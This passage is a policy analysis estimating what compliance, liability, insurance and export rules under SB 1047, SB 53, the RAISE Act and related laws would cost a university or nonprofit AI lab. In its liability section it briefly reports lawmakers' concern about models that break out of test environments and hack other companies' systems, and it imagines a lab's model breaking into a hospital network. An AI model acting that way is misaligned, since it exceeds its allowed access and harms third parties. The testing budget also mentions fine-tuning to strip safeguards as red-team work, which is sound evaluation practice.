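*New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an unverified document generated by a chatbot, is detailed enough to use as a check. It estimates 2,100 to 2,800 hours of work in the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At $82 an hour, this comes to $172,000 to $230,000 in the first year and $98,000 to $131,000 a year after that. The estimate includes 400 to 600 first-year hours for the safety protocol, which seems reasonable because two senior people working half their time for three months would put in about 520 hours.

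*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites larger estimates of what compliance with the EU AI Act could cost, up to €400,000 or up to 17% on top of development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% to a 2021 paper by Laurer and colleagues. The Act had no rules for general-purpose models in 2021, so the 17% can't be an estimate of what those rules cost. For the example lab's $150 million training run, 17% would be $25.5 million, enough to employ about 150 people for a year at the Defense Department's rate. But paperwork doesn't grow in proportion to the number of chips. The €400,000 figure is at least believable for a small organization starting from nothing.

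### An estimate for the example lab

Testing is the largest item and the least certain. The estimate below has four parts:

- Four staff members work on the tests for six months ($341,000).
- Ten outside specialists, such as virologists and professional hackers, spend two weeks each at $200 an hour ($160,000).
- The lab makes ten attempts to strip out the model's safeguards by fine-tuning, using 10^22 operations each time ($139,000 on H100s at $2 an hour).
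- Sixty novices spend 40 hours each, at $50 an hour, on harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, half of them with the model's help ($120,000).

The staffing levels and outside rates are assumptions. A lab with a weak model could skip the trial with novices, and one with a very capable model might need several.

| Duty under SB 1047 | Basis of the estimate | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
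| Written protocol | 400–600 hours, then 100 for the yearly review | $33,000–49,000 | $8,000 |
| Tests and records | The four parts above, then a tenth of that for reevaluation | $760,000 | $76,000 |
| Outside audit | Three auditors for six weeks at $250–400 an hour, plus 500 hours of the lab's time | $221,000–329,000 | $221,000–329,000 |
| Signed statement | 150 hours, plus 40 hours of outside lawyers at $500 | $32,000 | $32,000 |
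| Incident procedures | 80 hours, with no actual incident | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Staff notices and complaints | 100 hours | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1.1–1.2 million** | **$350,000–460,000** |

The first-year total is 3.5% to 4% of the lab's budget. If the paperwork takes nearly twice as long as assumed here, as the chatbot estimated, the total rises by only about $100,000. If testing costs twice as much, the total rises to nearly $2 million, so better information about test prices would improve the estimate more than would better information about paperwork.

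An incident would cost extra. If five people spent a week on it, their time would cost about $16,000, before any legal fees.

SB 53 would cost much less. The standalone nonprofit would need a hundred hours for a transparency report, notices and an incident procedure, at a cost of about $8,000. The university would need those hundred hours too, plus 400 to 600 for its framework, perhaps 333 for the summaries of internal risks (based on the Commerce figure, which is also for quarterly reports), and 100 for the complaints process. That would cost $77,000 to $93,000, on top of the $41,000 already estimated for describing its security. Proper testing, if the university chose to do it, would add $760,000, the same as under SB 1047.

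### Fixed costs on a small budget

Most of these costs hardly depend on the developer's size. Writing a protocol takes about as long for a lab with 50 employees as for a company with 5,000, and preparing a signed statement takes as much work for either. Testing costs depend more on the number of models a developer releases than on the size of the models. A first-year cost of $1.1 million is 3.7% of the example lab's budget, 0.8% of what Ai2 spent in 2024, and about 0.04% of the annual spending of a company that spends $3 billion a year.

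The difference is even larger for companies that already do much of the work. Anthropic told the committee that SB 53 would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. For those companies, the law mostly adds deadlines and the risk of a fine. A university lab training its first large model would have to write a safety framework from scratch.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that developers with enough computing to be covered will tend to have the resources for regulatory scrutiny, and that compliance will cost a small fraction of what development does. The cost is a small fraction for the example lab, where $1.1 million is 0.6% of the budget and donated computing combined. But when the computing is donated, having enough to be covered doesn't mean a lab can afford the scrutiny, because it can't pay an auditor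 with computing. A donor could fix this fairly easily by adding 1% in cash to a gift of computing, which for this lab would be $1.5 million, enough to cover the first year and most of the second.

### What Apertus had to document

The Swiss Apertus project is the best example of an academic group preparing a large model for the EU AI Act. It published a summary of its training data and a document on the EU's code of practice alongside the model. Its training run used less compute than the Act's threshold for systemic risk, so the requirements for safety tests and incident reports didn't apply.

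Much of the work went into the data. The technical report, *Apertus* (2025), describes how the team removed text from websites whose owners had once allowed crawlers to copy it but later objected. The team also filtered out personal information and trained the model to be less likely to reproduce passages word for word. These steps are hard to cost separately, because a team building a good model would have filtered its data anyway.

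Following these rules was also part of the project's purpose. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), which compares the options open to governments, the team built its own model from scratch partly to show that developers could respect data rights and still make a useful model. A group that wanted only the best benchmark scores would have found the same rules more frustrating.

The report's acknowledgments suggest that universities can keep such costs down by drawing on their own experts. They list the management of both universities and the supercomputing center, staff at Hugging Face and the telecom company Swisscom, and dozens of individuals, including Stefan Bechtold, a professor of intellectual property at ETH Zurich. The acknowledgments don't describe each person's contribution, but a university with a copyright expert on its faculty can get advice that a standalone nonprofit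 would have to buy.

Suppose the EU documents took two people six months of full-time work, which is probably an overestimate. At the Defense Department's rate, that would be about $171,000, or 2% of the $8.8 million that the original training run would have cost at market prices. Apertus therefore shows that a national consortium can handle transparency rules, but it isn't much help in estimating the cost of dangerous-capability tests or audits.

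### If the developer must prove safety first

Under SB 1047, the lab would have decided for itself whether its model was safe enough to release, and the Attorney General could have sued if the lab had been careless. Nuclear plants and railways often face a stricter requirement, under which the operator must convince a regulator that its system is safe before starting operations. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) considers doing the same for AI. In a safety case, the developer presents its argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until that argument succeeds.

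A lab whose tests are inconclusive may still be able to release its model under a rule of reasonable care, but under a duty to prove safety it has to wait and do more tests. A lab with one model and a three-year grant can't wait long.

Buhl and colleagues separate the cost of managing risk well from the cost of documenting it. Only developers who don't already manage risk to a high standard bear the first cost, and a new university lab would probably be one of them. Paying three people to write a safety case for six months would cost $256,000, and an outside review as long as the audit above would cost $180,000 to $288,000. Together, these would add roughly half a million dollars to the cost of testing, if the safety case succeeded the first time.

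One sketch in the paper sets the limit at a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No lab could show that it meets this limit from its safety record alone. If the chance of disaster is p a year, the probability of getting through n years safely is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. For p = 10^-7, that is about 30 million years without a disaster. The lab would have to argue that its model isn't capable of causing such a disaster, and the regulator would have to decide whether to accept the argument.

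That argument is harder to make for a model with open weights. The same sketch leaves a safety margin for later improvements, including further training that uses a tenth of the original computing, and calls for a new safety case once the margin is used up. A company can withdraw its model at that point, but the example lab can't recall downloaded copies, so it would need a much wider margin from the start. Even testing the effect of that further training directly would cost $15 million in computing, half the lab's yearly budget. The case is easier to make for a typical academic model, because stronger open-weight models are usually available already, so its release would add little risk.

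Buhl and colleagues prefer safety cases to specific rules under certain conditions, two of which matter for universities. The first is that the law covers few developers, which would still be true if it covered a university or two. The second is that those developers can afford the cost. Buhl and colleagues expect this to hold because frontier development takes so many resources that only relatively wealthy companies are likely to be covered, but they note that nonprofits could in theory be covered too. The example lab is such a nonprofit, or a small unit of a university, and most of its resources are borrowed chips.

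In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting with broad principles, partly because they expect frontier developers to cope with uncertainty about what regulators want. They write that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if developers can't. For a small lab, a published list of required tests would be cheaper than an open-ended argument that its model is safe, and the lab would know when it had finished. But the list might miss a danger that nobody had thought of when the regulator wrote it. A regulator could offer small developers the list and keep the power to ask for a full safety case when a model did unexpectedly well on the tests.

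## Liability and insurance for universities and nonprofits

A lab can budget for tests and security staff, but it can't know in advance what a serious lawsuit would cost. Penalties punish a developer for breaking a rule and go to the state, while damages compensate for harm. Under an insurance requirement, a developer must buy insurance or prove that it has enough money before anything goes wrong. SB 1047 would have exposed the example lab to penalties and damages, but it did not require insurance.

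### The penalty under SB 1047

The example lab could have faced penalties of up to $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one, or 10% and 30% of the market price of its donated computing. A fall in cloud prices after training would not have reduced these maximums.

In AGORA's copy of the bill, the penalty applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Filing a compliance statement late would not normally meet this condition, although the Attorney General could still have asked a court to order the lab to file it.

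The harm did not have to be catastrophic, however. The bill's $500 million figure is part of its definition of a critical harm, a term the penalty clause doesn't use. If somebody stole the weights because the lab had neglected its security, the theft alone might have been enough to make the lab liable for up to $15 million.

It is also unclear how a court would have counted violations. A single break-in could involve weak security, an ignored protocol and a late incident report. If the court counted these as a first violation and two later ones, the maximum penalty would have been $105 million. The bill capped penalties for related violations at $10 million for auditors and operators of computing clusters, but had no such cap for developers.

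A court would probably have imposed a much smaller penalty on a small nonprofit. In 2005, the California Supreme Court reviewed a $14.8 million penalty against a tobacco company and listed the defendant's ability to pay among the factors for deciding whether a fine is unconstitutionally excessive. A lab inside a university with $6 billion in revenue would have a much weaker argument that it couldn't pay.

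### Damages

The Attorney General could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, and legal costs. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* gives four conditions for damages: the model caused or materially enabled a critical harm, it was large enough for the bill to cover, a search engine or weaker model could not have done the same, and the developer failed to take reasonable care.

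The bill let the Attorney General seek damages for any violation and did not explicitly require the harm to be critical. If a thief used a lab's badly protected model to take $2 million from a bank, the state could have argued that the lab owed that amount.

Victims could also have sued on their own under existing negligence law. They would have had to show that the lab's carelessness led to their injury, which is difficult when a stranger has committed a crime with a modified copy. But a lab that lost could owe an enormous amount. Damages of $500 million would be about 8% of the example university's annual revenue and nearly 17 times the lab's annual budget.

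### Research agreements and spin-offs

SB 1047 would have voided contract terms that waived liability for a violation, or shifted that liability to someone else in exchange for access to a developer's products. A company that gives professors access to an unreleased model may ask their university for an indemnity, a promise to cover the company's losses. The bill would have protected the university from having to pay for the company's own violations.

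The same clause would have restricted the example lab. Open-weight licenses usually disclaim all responsibility, but the disclaimer would not have protected the lab from liability under the bill. The lab also could not have required everyone who downloaded the model to cover the lab's penalties.

Read literally, the clause voids a company's promise to cover a lab's liability in return for early access to the model, even if the company is rich, willing and well advised. The company could apparently give the lab money for legal costs if it got no access in return. Ordinary insurance would also be allowed, since an insurer takes on liability in exchange for a premium.

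A university might consider moving its lab into a separate nonprofit to protect its endowment. But the bill required courts to hold affiliated organizations jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and the structure would frustrate recovery. A university that set up a separate lab for ordinary research reasons would have had a good defense, but one that did so a month before training began might not have.

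### Proposals since the veto

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly rely on disclosure and fairly small penalties, so the debate over liability has moved to the federal level. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) writes that the Trump administration is embracing liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland expects conflict over who pays.

The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. In a statement from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs complains of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A university could easily have such an accident. If the example lab tested its model on a campus network and the model broke into a hospital, the hospital would normally have to show that the lab had been careless. If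 the final bill instead made developers pay regardless of care, which lawyers call strict liability, good testing would make the accident less likely but would not be a defense.

If "their models" in the bill includes downloaded copies, an open-weight developer could also be liable for what its model does on computers it does not control. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an AI safety nonprofit, would address part of this problem. It would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, except where a third party had substantially altered the model. That exception seems to cover fine-tuning a model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, but not typing a clever prompt into an unmodified copy.

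Two narrower proposals also concern AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A university that trains and runs an agent could be liable as both developer and operator.

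The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would create a federal product liability law for AI. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, broken warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. A design claim can depend on whether the developer had a reasonable alternative. Someone injured with the help of the example lab's model could argue that keeping the weights private and running a monitored chatbot was a reasonable alternative.

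That bill would also apply to every suit filed after its enactment, even if the harm or the conduct came earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. A company could withdraw an old model in response, but the example lab couldn't, so plaintiffs could still challenge its release decision under rules that Congress wrote afterward.

Some proposals instead offer developers protection from lawsuits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls ordinary liability a "stick" and describes a "carrot" of immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. The example lab might like this bargain because it already plans to publish almost everything, and audits, estimated earlier at $221,000 to $329,000 a year, would cost far less than one lost lawsuit. However, victims would lose their claim against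 the lab and would go uncompensated unless someone else paid them.

Europe is also extending strict liability to software by treating it as a product. The revised rules are due to apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. They exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so an academic release could be exempt while a company's equivalent might not be.

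Insurance requirements are rarer. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act don't have one, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors mentioned civil penalties but not insurance when they announced it. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, along with liability caps of €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other losses. In the United States, the law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for compulsory insurance, with more coverage for models that could do more harm, because a developer may cause far more damage than it can pay for.

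### How universities insure themselves

Large universities pay small claims from their own reserves and insure against bigger ones. The University of California, for instance, owns an insurance company called Fiat Lux. Smaller institutions often join a pool. United Educators, for example, belongs to the schools and universities it insures. It began in 1987, after commercial insurers raised their prices or stopped covering many schools.

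Harvard had three layers of coverage for the lawsuit over its admissions policy. It had to pay the first $2.5 million itself, followed by a $25 million policy from one insurer and a $15 million policy from Zurich. Because Harvard told Zurich about the suit more than a year after the deadline, a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that Zurich owed nothing. Even with Zurich's policy, the three layers came to $42.5 million, less than a tenth of the smallest amount of damage that SB 1047 counted as critical.

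Deadlines like Harvard's are a particular problem for open-weight models. Liability policies typically cover either claims that arrive during the policy year or injuries that happen during it. Either way, a policy the example lab bought in the year of release wouldn't cover an attack ten years later. The lab would have to keep buying insurance for as long as people had copies of the model.

A university's cyber insurance probably wouldn't fill the gap. These policies mainly pay for the university's own costs after an attack, such as restoring systems and notifying people whose data leaked, and they commonly exclude physical injury. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude the most damaging attacks by foreign states from standalone cyber policies. If a foreign intelligence service stole the lab's weights and used them to attack a power grid, several of the university's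 policies might each exclude a different part of the damage.

Penalties are harder still to insure. California doesn't allow insurers to pay punitive damages, and a court might well treat a civil penalty the same way. The example lab should therefore assume that it would have to pay a $15 million penalty itself, even if it were well insured against damages.

### Immunity for public universities

A public university may have immunity from some lawsuits, which insurance can't provide. Under the Eleventh Amendment to the US Constitution, private people generally can't sue a state for damages in federal court, and most state universities count as part of the state. In 1997 the US Supreme Court upheld this immunity for the University of California in a case about a nuclear weapons laboratory it managed, even though the federal government had promised to reimburse the university.

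States differ in how much they protect public universities from lawsuits. Texas limits most claims against the state to $250,000 per person and $500,000 per event, and allows them only for certain causes, such as vehicle accidents and the use of tangible property. The Texas Supreme Court held in 1994 that the information in a patient's medical records was not tangible property, so someone harmed with the help of a UT Austin model might recover nothing. California gives its public universities less protection, making them liable for their employees' negligence but not for punitive damages.

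Some private universities have a weaker form of protection. Massachusetts caps many negligence claims against charities at $20,000, unless the activity was primarily commercial. MIT could plausibly invoke that cap for a model it trained and released as research. California's courts abolished charitable immunity in 1951, so a Stanford lab couldn't invoke similar protection there.

Immunity lowers the university's research costs but leaves the injured person with medical bills. It also makes the developer less careful, unless a regulator or the university's own rules require precautions.

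### Why a standalone nonprofit has less to lose

A small nonprofit gets a similar advantage from having few assets. Suppose the standalone lab has $20 million in assets, and its carelessness creates a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $500 million in damage. The expected damage is $500,000 a year, but the lab can lose only its $20 million, so its own expected loss is $20,000 a year.

Now suppose a safety measure costs $100,000 a year and removes the risk. The measure is clearly worth buying, and a university that would have to pay the full $500 million has a financial reason to buy it. The nonprofit doesn't. (Most people who run a nonprofit lab would also care about not killing anyone, so this overstates the problem. It still matters when the staff disagree about how dangerous the model is.)

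After a disaster, the nonprofit could go bankrupt and close while its model stayed in circulation. Compulsory insurance could correct this, because the insurer would have to pay the victims and would therefore want the lab to adopt the safety measure first. That works only if an insurer will sell the policy and can tell careful labs from careless ones.

### What insurers offer

Insurers have mostly been moving away from AI risks. Since January 2026, optional clauses from Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, have let American insurers sell general liability policies that exclude injuries and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several other kinds of policy. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September paper from the Center for Strategic and International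 Studies, a think tank, Allen (2026) proposed four government interventions to build up the market. The paper treats insurance as something that could speed up the use of AI.

Specialist AI insurance exists. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the startup Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, for losses from chatbots and other AI tools that malfunction. These products suit a business whose chatbot gives customers bad advice, but they are a poor match for a lab worried that outsiders will use its model to make a weapon.

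Even the largest developers have had trouble getting enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. Even the full $300 million would not cover a single critical harm as defined in SB 1047.

No insurer appears to publish a price for covering a frontier developer against catastrophe. A rough estimate is possible if insurers pay out half of what they collect and keep the rest for expenses, profit and the cost of holding reserves:

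premium = 2 × yearly chance of a total loss × amount of cover

| Yearly chance of a claim that uses up the policy | $50 million of cover | $500 million of cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| 1 in 100 | $1 million | $10 million |

The probabilities are invented, and there is no record of past disasters from which to calculate real ones. At a probability of one in a thousand, $500 million of cover would cost about as much as the lab's first year of testing, audits and paperwork under SB 1047. At one in a hundred, it would cost a third of the lab's budget. An insurer that couldn't tell which row applied to the lab would probably charge the premium for one of the higher-risk rows, or refuse to insure it.

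Developers could also insure each other. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Rajiv Dattani co-founded a company that insures AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in the market as well as some knowledge of it.

An academic member would care mostly about how the mutual divided its losses. If ten members shared a $1 billion loss equally, each would owe $100 million, more than three times the example lab's budget. If they instead paid in proportion to revenue, and their combined revenue was $100 billion, the standalone lab with $30 million would owe $300,000. A lab inside the $6 billion university would owe $60 million for the same model.

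### The university reactor precedent

About two dozen US universities run nuclear reactors, so the United States already has rules for insuring universities that operate something dangerous. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the owner of a large power reactor must carry $500 million in private insurance. If an accident at any such plant costs more than that, every owner of a large power reactor must contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor.

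Section 170 of the Atomic Energy Act exempts nonprofit educational institutions from the insurance requirement when they hold a reactor license for educational activities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission covers their liability above $250,000, up to $500 million for each accident. If a state university is immune from lawsuits, the Commission must pay victims what it would owe if the university could be sued. Congress extended these arrangements in 2024 for another 40 years.

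The exemption only spares universities from buying the first layer of insurance. Companies with small research reactors also get federal cover, but they must first buy some insurance themselves, such as $1.5 million of coverage for a one-megawatt reactor. Universities still need a license and face federal safety inspections.

An AI version would suit the example lab well, because its own share of a $500 million disaster would be $250,000, less than 1% of its yearly budget. Victims would get paid even if the developer was a poor nonprofit or a state university immune from lawsuits. The government could afford it, too. If the chance of such a disaster were one in a thousand each year, covering the lab would cost taxpayers about $500,000 a year on average. If society wants universities to study powerful models, it seems fair for society to carry some of the risk, as it does when they train nuclear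 engineers.

University reactors are an imperfect comparison because they are so small. MIT's has a thermal power of 6 megawatts, about 0.2% of a large power reactor's, so it contains far less radioactive material that could escape. The example lab's training run, by contrast, is large enough to exceed the threshold in California's and New York's laws. Apertus 1.5, at 7% of that threshold, is a better match for a university reactor, but those laws don't cover it.

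A reactor also stays in its building. Inspectors can visit it, the Commission can order the university to shut it down, and any accident happens at a known site. Once people have downloaded a model, no inspector can find all the copies, and one release could lead to several disasters. An indemnity with a limit for each accident could therefore cost the government many times $500 million. Strangers would also cause many of the worst harms on purpose, using copies the university no longer controls.

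This objection is much weaker before release. While the lab keeps the weights on guarded machines and researchers use the model there, a regulator can inspect the site and order a shutdown, as it can with a reactor. Federal cover for that period would be a reasonable extension of the precedent. Covering an open release is a much bigger commitment, and the government would have good reason to test the model before agreeing to pay for harm people cause with it.

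## Duties that reach universities without a covered model

A university that never trains a large model can still be affected by frontier AI rules if it operates a computing cluster or works on or uses a company's model. SB 1047 had duties for cluster operators and for developers' contractors, but the laws that California and New York later passed contain very few of either. The biggest disruption so far came from a federal export order in June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from all customers, including universities, for nearly three weeks.

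### How large a cluster had to be

AGORA's copy of SB 1047 defines a computing cluster as a set of connected machines that can train AI, with a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At an H100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, the usual precision for training, the threshold works out as:

10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips

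But the bill counted "integer or floating-point" operations and didn't specify a numerical precision. Nvidia advertises up to 3,958 trillion operations per second for an H100 with 8-bit numbers, and at that speed about 25,000 chips are enough. That figure includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips, and an operator could fairly argue that these shouldn't count. Without them, it would take about 51,000 chips.

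Newer chips make the ambiguity worse. A cluster would need about 44,000 Blackwell chips to meet the threshold at 16-bit precision, but only about 5,600 at the fastest advertised speed, which uses 4-bit numbers. SB 1047 provided for yearly updates to its model thresholds but not to its definition of a cluster, so the definition would have covered smaller machines with each generation of chips.

| Machine | Chips | Share of 10^20 at 16-bit | Share at the fastest advertised speed |
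|---|---|---|---|
| Marlowe, Stanford | 248 H100 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Horizon, UT Austin (planned size) | About 4,000 Blackwell | 9% | 72% |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752, H100 class | 11% | 43% |
| El Capitan, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | About 44,500 AMD MI300A | 44% | 175% |
| Equinox, Argonne (announced size) | 10,000 Blackwell | 23% | 180% |
| Solstice, Argonne (announced size) | 100,000 Blackwell | 225% | 1,800% |

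(The shares are estimates from the chips' peak speeds.)

None of the university machines reaches 10^20 on either count. The bill would have applied most clearly to Stanford, which is private and in California, but its machine, Marlowe, would have to be about a hundred times larger to reach the threshold. El Capitan, also in California, reaches it at its fastest speed, but Livermore uses the machine mainly for classified federal nuclear weapons work, so California might have had little power over it.

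### What a cluster operator had to do

A university that passed 10^20 would have needed written procedures for any customer who used enough computing to train a covered model. It would have had to check the customer's identity and payment details, ask what the computing was for, judge whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and be able to shut the customer's work down. It would have had to repeat the checks each time the customer came back for computing at that scale. It would also have had to log the internet address and time of each access, keep its records for seven years, and give them to the Attorney General on request.

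Very few academic customers would have triggered this duty. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at 40% of its peak, needs 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. One research group would therefore have to use the whole machine for about a month, and university centers usually divide their machines among many projects. However, the bill didn't specify the period over which an operator should add up a customer's use, and a group using a steady 1% of the machine would reach 10^26 operations in about eight years. It is also unclear whether a professor who gets free time on the university's own cluster is a "customer".

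The cost would have been small. Research computing centers already give each user a named account, ask for a project description, and keep access logs, and their scheduling software can cancel any job. If a center spent 80 hours writing the procedures and 120 hours improving its logs and testing the shutdown, the labor would cost $16,400 at the Defense Department's rate of $82 an hour. Keeping a terabyte of records for seven years at the University of Miami's price would add $4,900, for a total of about $21,000.

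Fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one gave operators a financial reason to comply. Professors might have objected more to the logs than to the expense. The University of California faculty who opposed Trellix worried about government access to academic data, and these logs would have shown when and from where each researcher connected. But the bill let operators limit the personal information they collected, for example by accepting an organization's contact details instead of an individual's.

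SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no duties for cluster operators.

### University staff who work on a company's model

Under SB 1047, a university that helped a company test or improve a covered model would not have become the model's developer unless it did enough fine-tuning itself. But as the company's contractor, it would have had some duties. Contractors could not stop their employees from telling the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that the developer was breaking the safety rules, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also could not retaliate against employees who did, or make misleading statements about their safety protocol.

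Suppose a company pays a university lab to test a model for biological risks, and a postdoc discovers that the company has been ignoring its own protocol. Under the bill, the university couldn't have used a confidentiality agreement to keep the postdoc from telling the state. That seems a light burden, since few universities would want to defend such an agreement in public. The bill took its definition of a contractor from a Labor Code section on public works. That definition fits a construction firm better than a professor who consults one day a week, so it's hard to know how many academics it would have included.

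Other duties would have come through the research agreement. A lab that received the weights would have had to follow the company's safety protocol, which might have meant keeping the weights on dedicated machines and restricting who could log in. Forty hours of contract review plus a day of training for each of five researchers would cost about $6,600 at the same hourly rate. If the company also required security similar to RAND's SL3, the cost would be closer to the millions estimated earlier for the example lab.

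Professors who advised a company on critical harms without pay mostly gained rights, since the company could not punish them for reporting concerns to the state. A contractor's staff could also use the company's anonymous complaints process. When a complaint accused the university of misconduct, the company had to give updates at least once a quarter to university officers who weren't involved in the alleged misconduct.

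SB 53's narrower protections don't cover outside advisers, but the law doesn't stop companies from passing duties on by contract. A large frontier developer must follow the security practices it publishes, so a lab that borrows the developer's unreleased weights should expect security conditions.

### Joint research under New York's law

Before Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Cameron Miller, a management professor at Syracuse University, argued against it in amNewYork's *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law*. Miller warned that the act could "disrupt how academic institutions partner with industry leaders" by creating new liabilities and delays while the government reviewed models for approval, which might make researchers hesitate to work with academics in New York. Miller also thought the academic exemption was too vague to protect joint projects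 that lead to commercial products, and that this vagueness threatened Empire AI.

The point about approval was wrong even at the time, because the bill let developers decide whether to release their models. The final law also addresses the worry about Empire AI by exempting it by name in New York State Senate's *Section 1426 Exceptions*.

The exemption doesn't cover a company that partners with a university. The company would have the same duties without the partnership, because they depend on its models and revenue, not its research partners. Switching from a lab at Syracuse to one at Yale wouldn't remove those duties as long as people in New York could still use the model.

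Miller's example of research at risk was a project in which Google DeepMind and Yale found a possible new route to cancer treatments. The model they used builds on Google's Gemma 2, which has 27 billion parameters and was trained on 13 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training Gemma 2 took about 2.1 × 10^24 operations, or 2% of New York's threshold, so the law would not have covered the project's model.

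The complaint is stronger in a few cases. A university and a company that jointly trained a model above the threshold would need to work out which parts counted as academic research. A company with 72 hours to report an incident will probably also want its partners to report problems within a day, which a small lab may find difficult on a weekend. Miller's remaining worry, that developers would cut off open-source tools for fear of what others did with them, is the same as the supply argument. That argument is weaker against RAISE than against SB 1047 because the final version of RAISE mostly requires disclosure.

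### Foreign students and controlled technology

American export controls also apply inside the United States. According to *Deemed exports*, guidance from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person in the country counts as exporting it. The rule covers most international students and postdocs, but not naturalized citizens or permanent residents. If exporting a technology to a student's home country requires a license, the university generally needs one before showing the technology to that student on campus.

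Universities can usually avoid this through an exclusion for fundamental research. BIS's regulation *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts technology and software that come out of such research if the researchers intend to publish them. The research must be of a kind that people ordinarily publish, and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

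The exclusion covers what a project produces, but not controlled technology that others give the researchers for the work. The example lab trains its own model and plans to publish the weights, so its foreign students can work on them without licenses. If a company instead lent the lab an unreleased model with controlled weights to study, those students would need licenses even if everyone planned to publish the findings.

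A project also loses the exclusion if its researchers accept limits on publication or on the citizenship of the team, according to guidance from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL). A sponsor may check a paper for its own confidential information, or delay it briefly to protect a patent. But a lab could lose the exclusion by agreeing to let a company approve or reject any paper that describes a way around its model's safeguards, even though that is a sensible safety precaution.

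The rule also fits badly with safety testing because software can become subject to export rules once researchers decide to keep it restricted. If the example lab found that its model gave real help with biological weapons and decided to withhold the weights, it could lose the exclusion immediately. The lab would then have to check whether its foreign students needed licenses, which export rules require only for certain technologies, destinations and users.

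No standing license requirement specifically covers model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced one for closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes. BIS began to rescind it that May and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. No academic model was trained with enough operations to fall under the rule, but it could have affected a university that wanted to share a company's closed weights with a colleague abroad.

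If such a control returned, a lab with ten foreign members working on controlled weights might spend 40 hours on each license application, or about $33,000 in total. BIS charges no fee, so staff time would be the main expense. The wait could be worse than the cost, since a doctoral student can't easily pause a thesis for months. If the license were refused, the student would have to find a new topic.

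### The June 2026 export order

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not block only foreign users on short notice.

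University users of every nationality therefore lost the models, as did everyone else. On June 26 the Commerce Department let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, which Anthropic described as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. An ordinary research lab would not fit that description. The department ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, and DW reported that Fable 5 would be available worldwide the next day.

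No university appears to have publicly reported what the interruption cost it. Most users probably lost little, because Anthropic's other models stayed available. A researcher halfway through an experiment on Fable 5 had a bigger problem, since results from a different model can't complete the same data set. If rebuilding an experiment took five people a week, their time would cost about $16,000.

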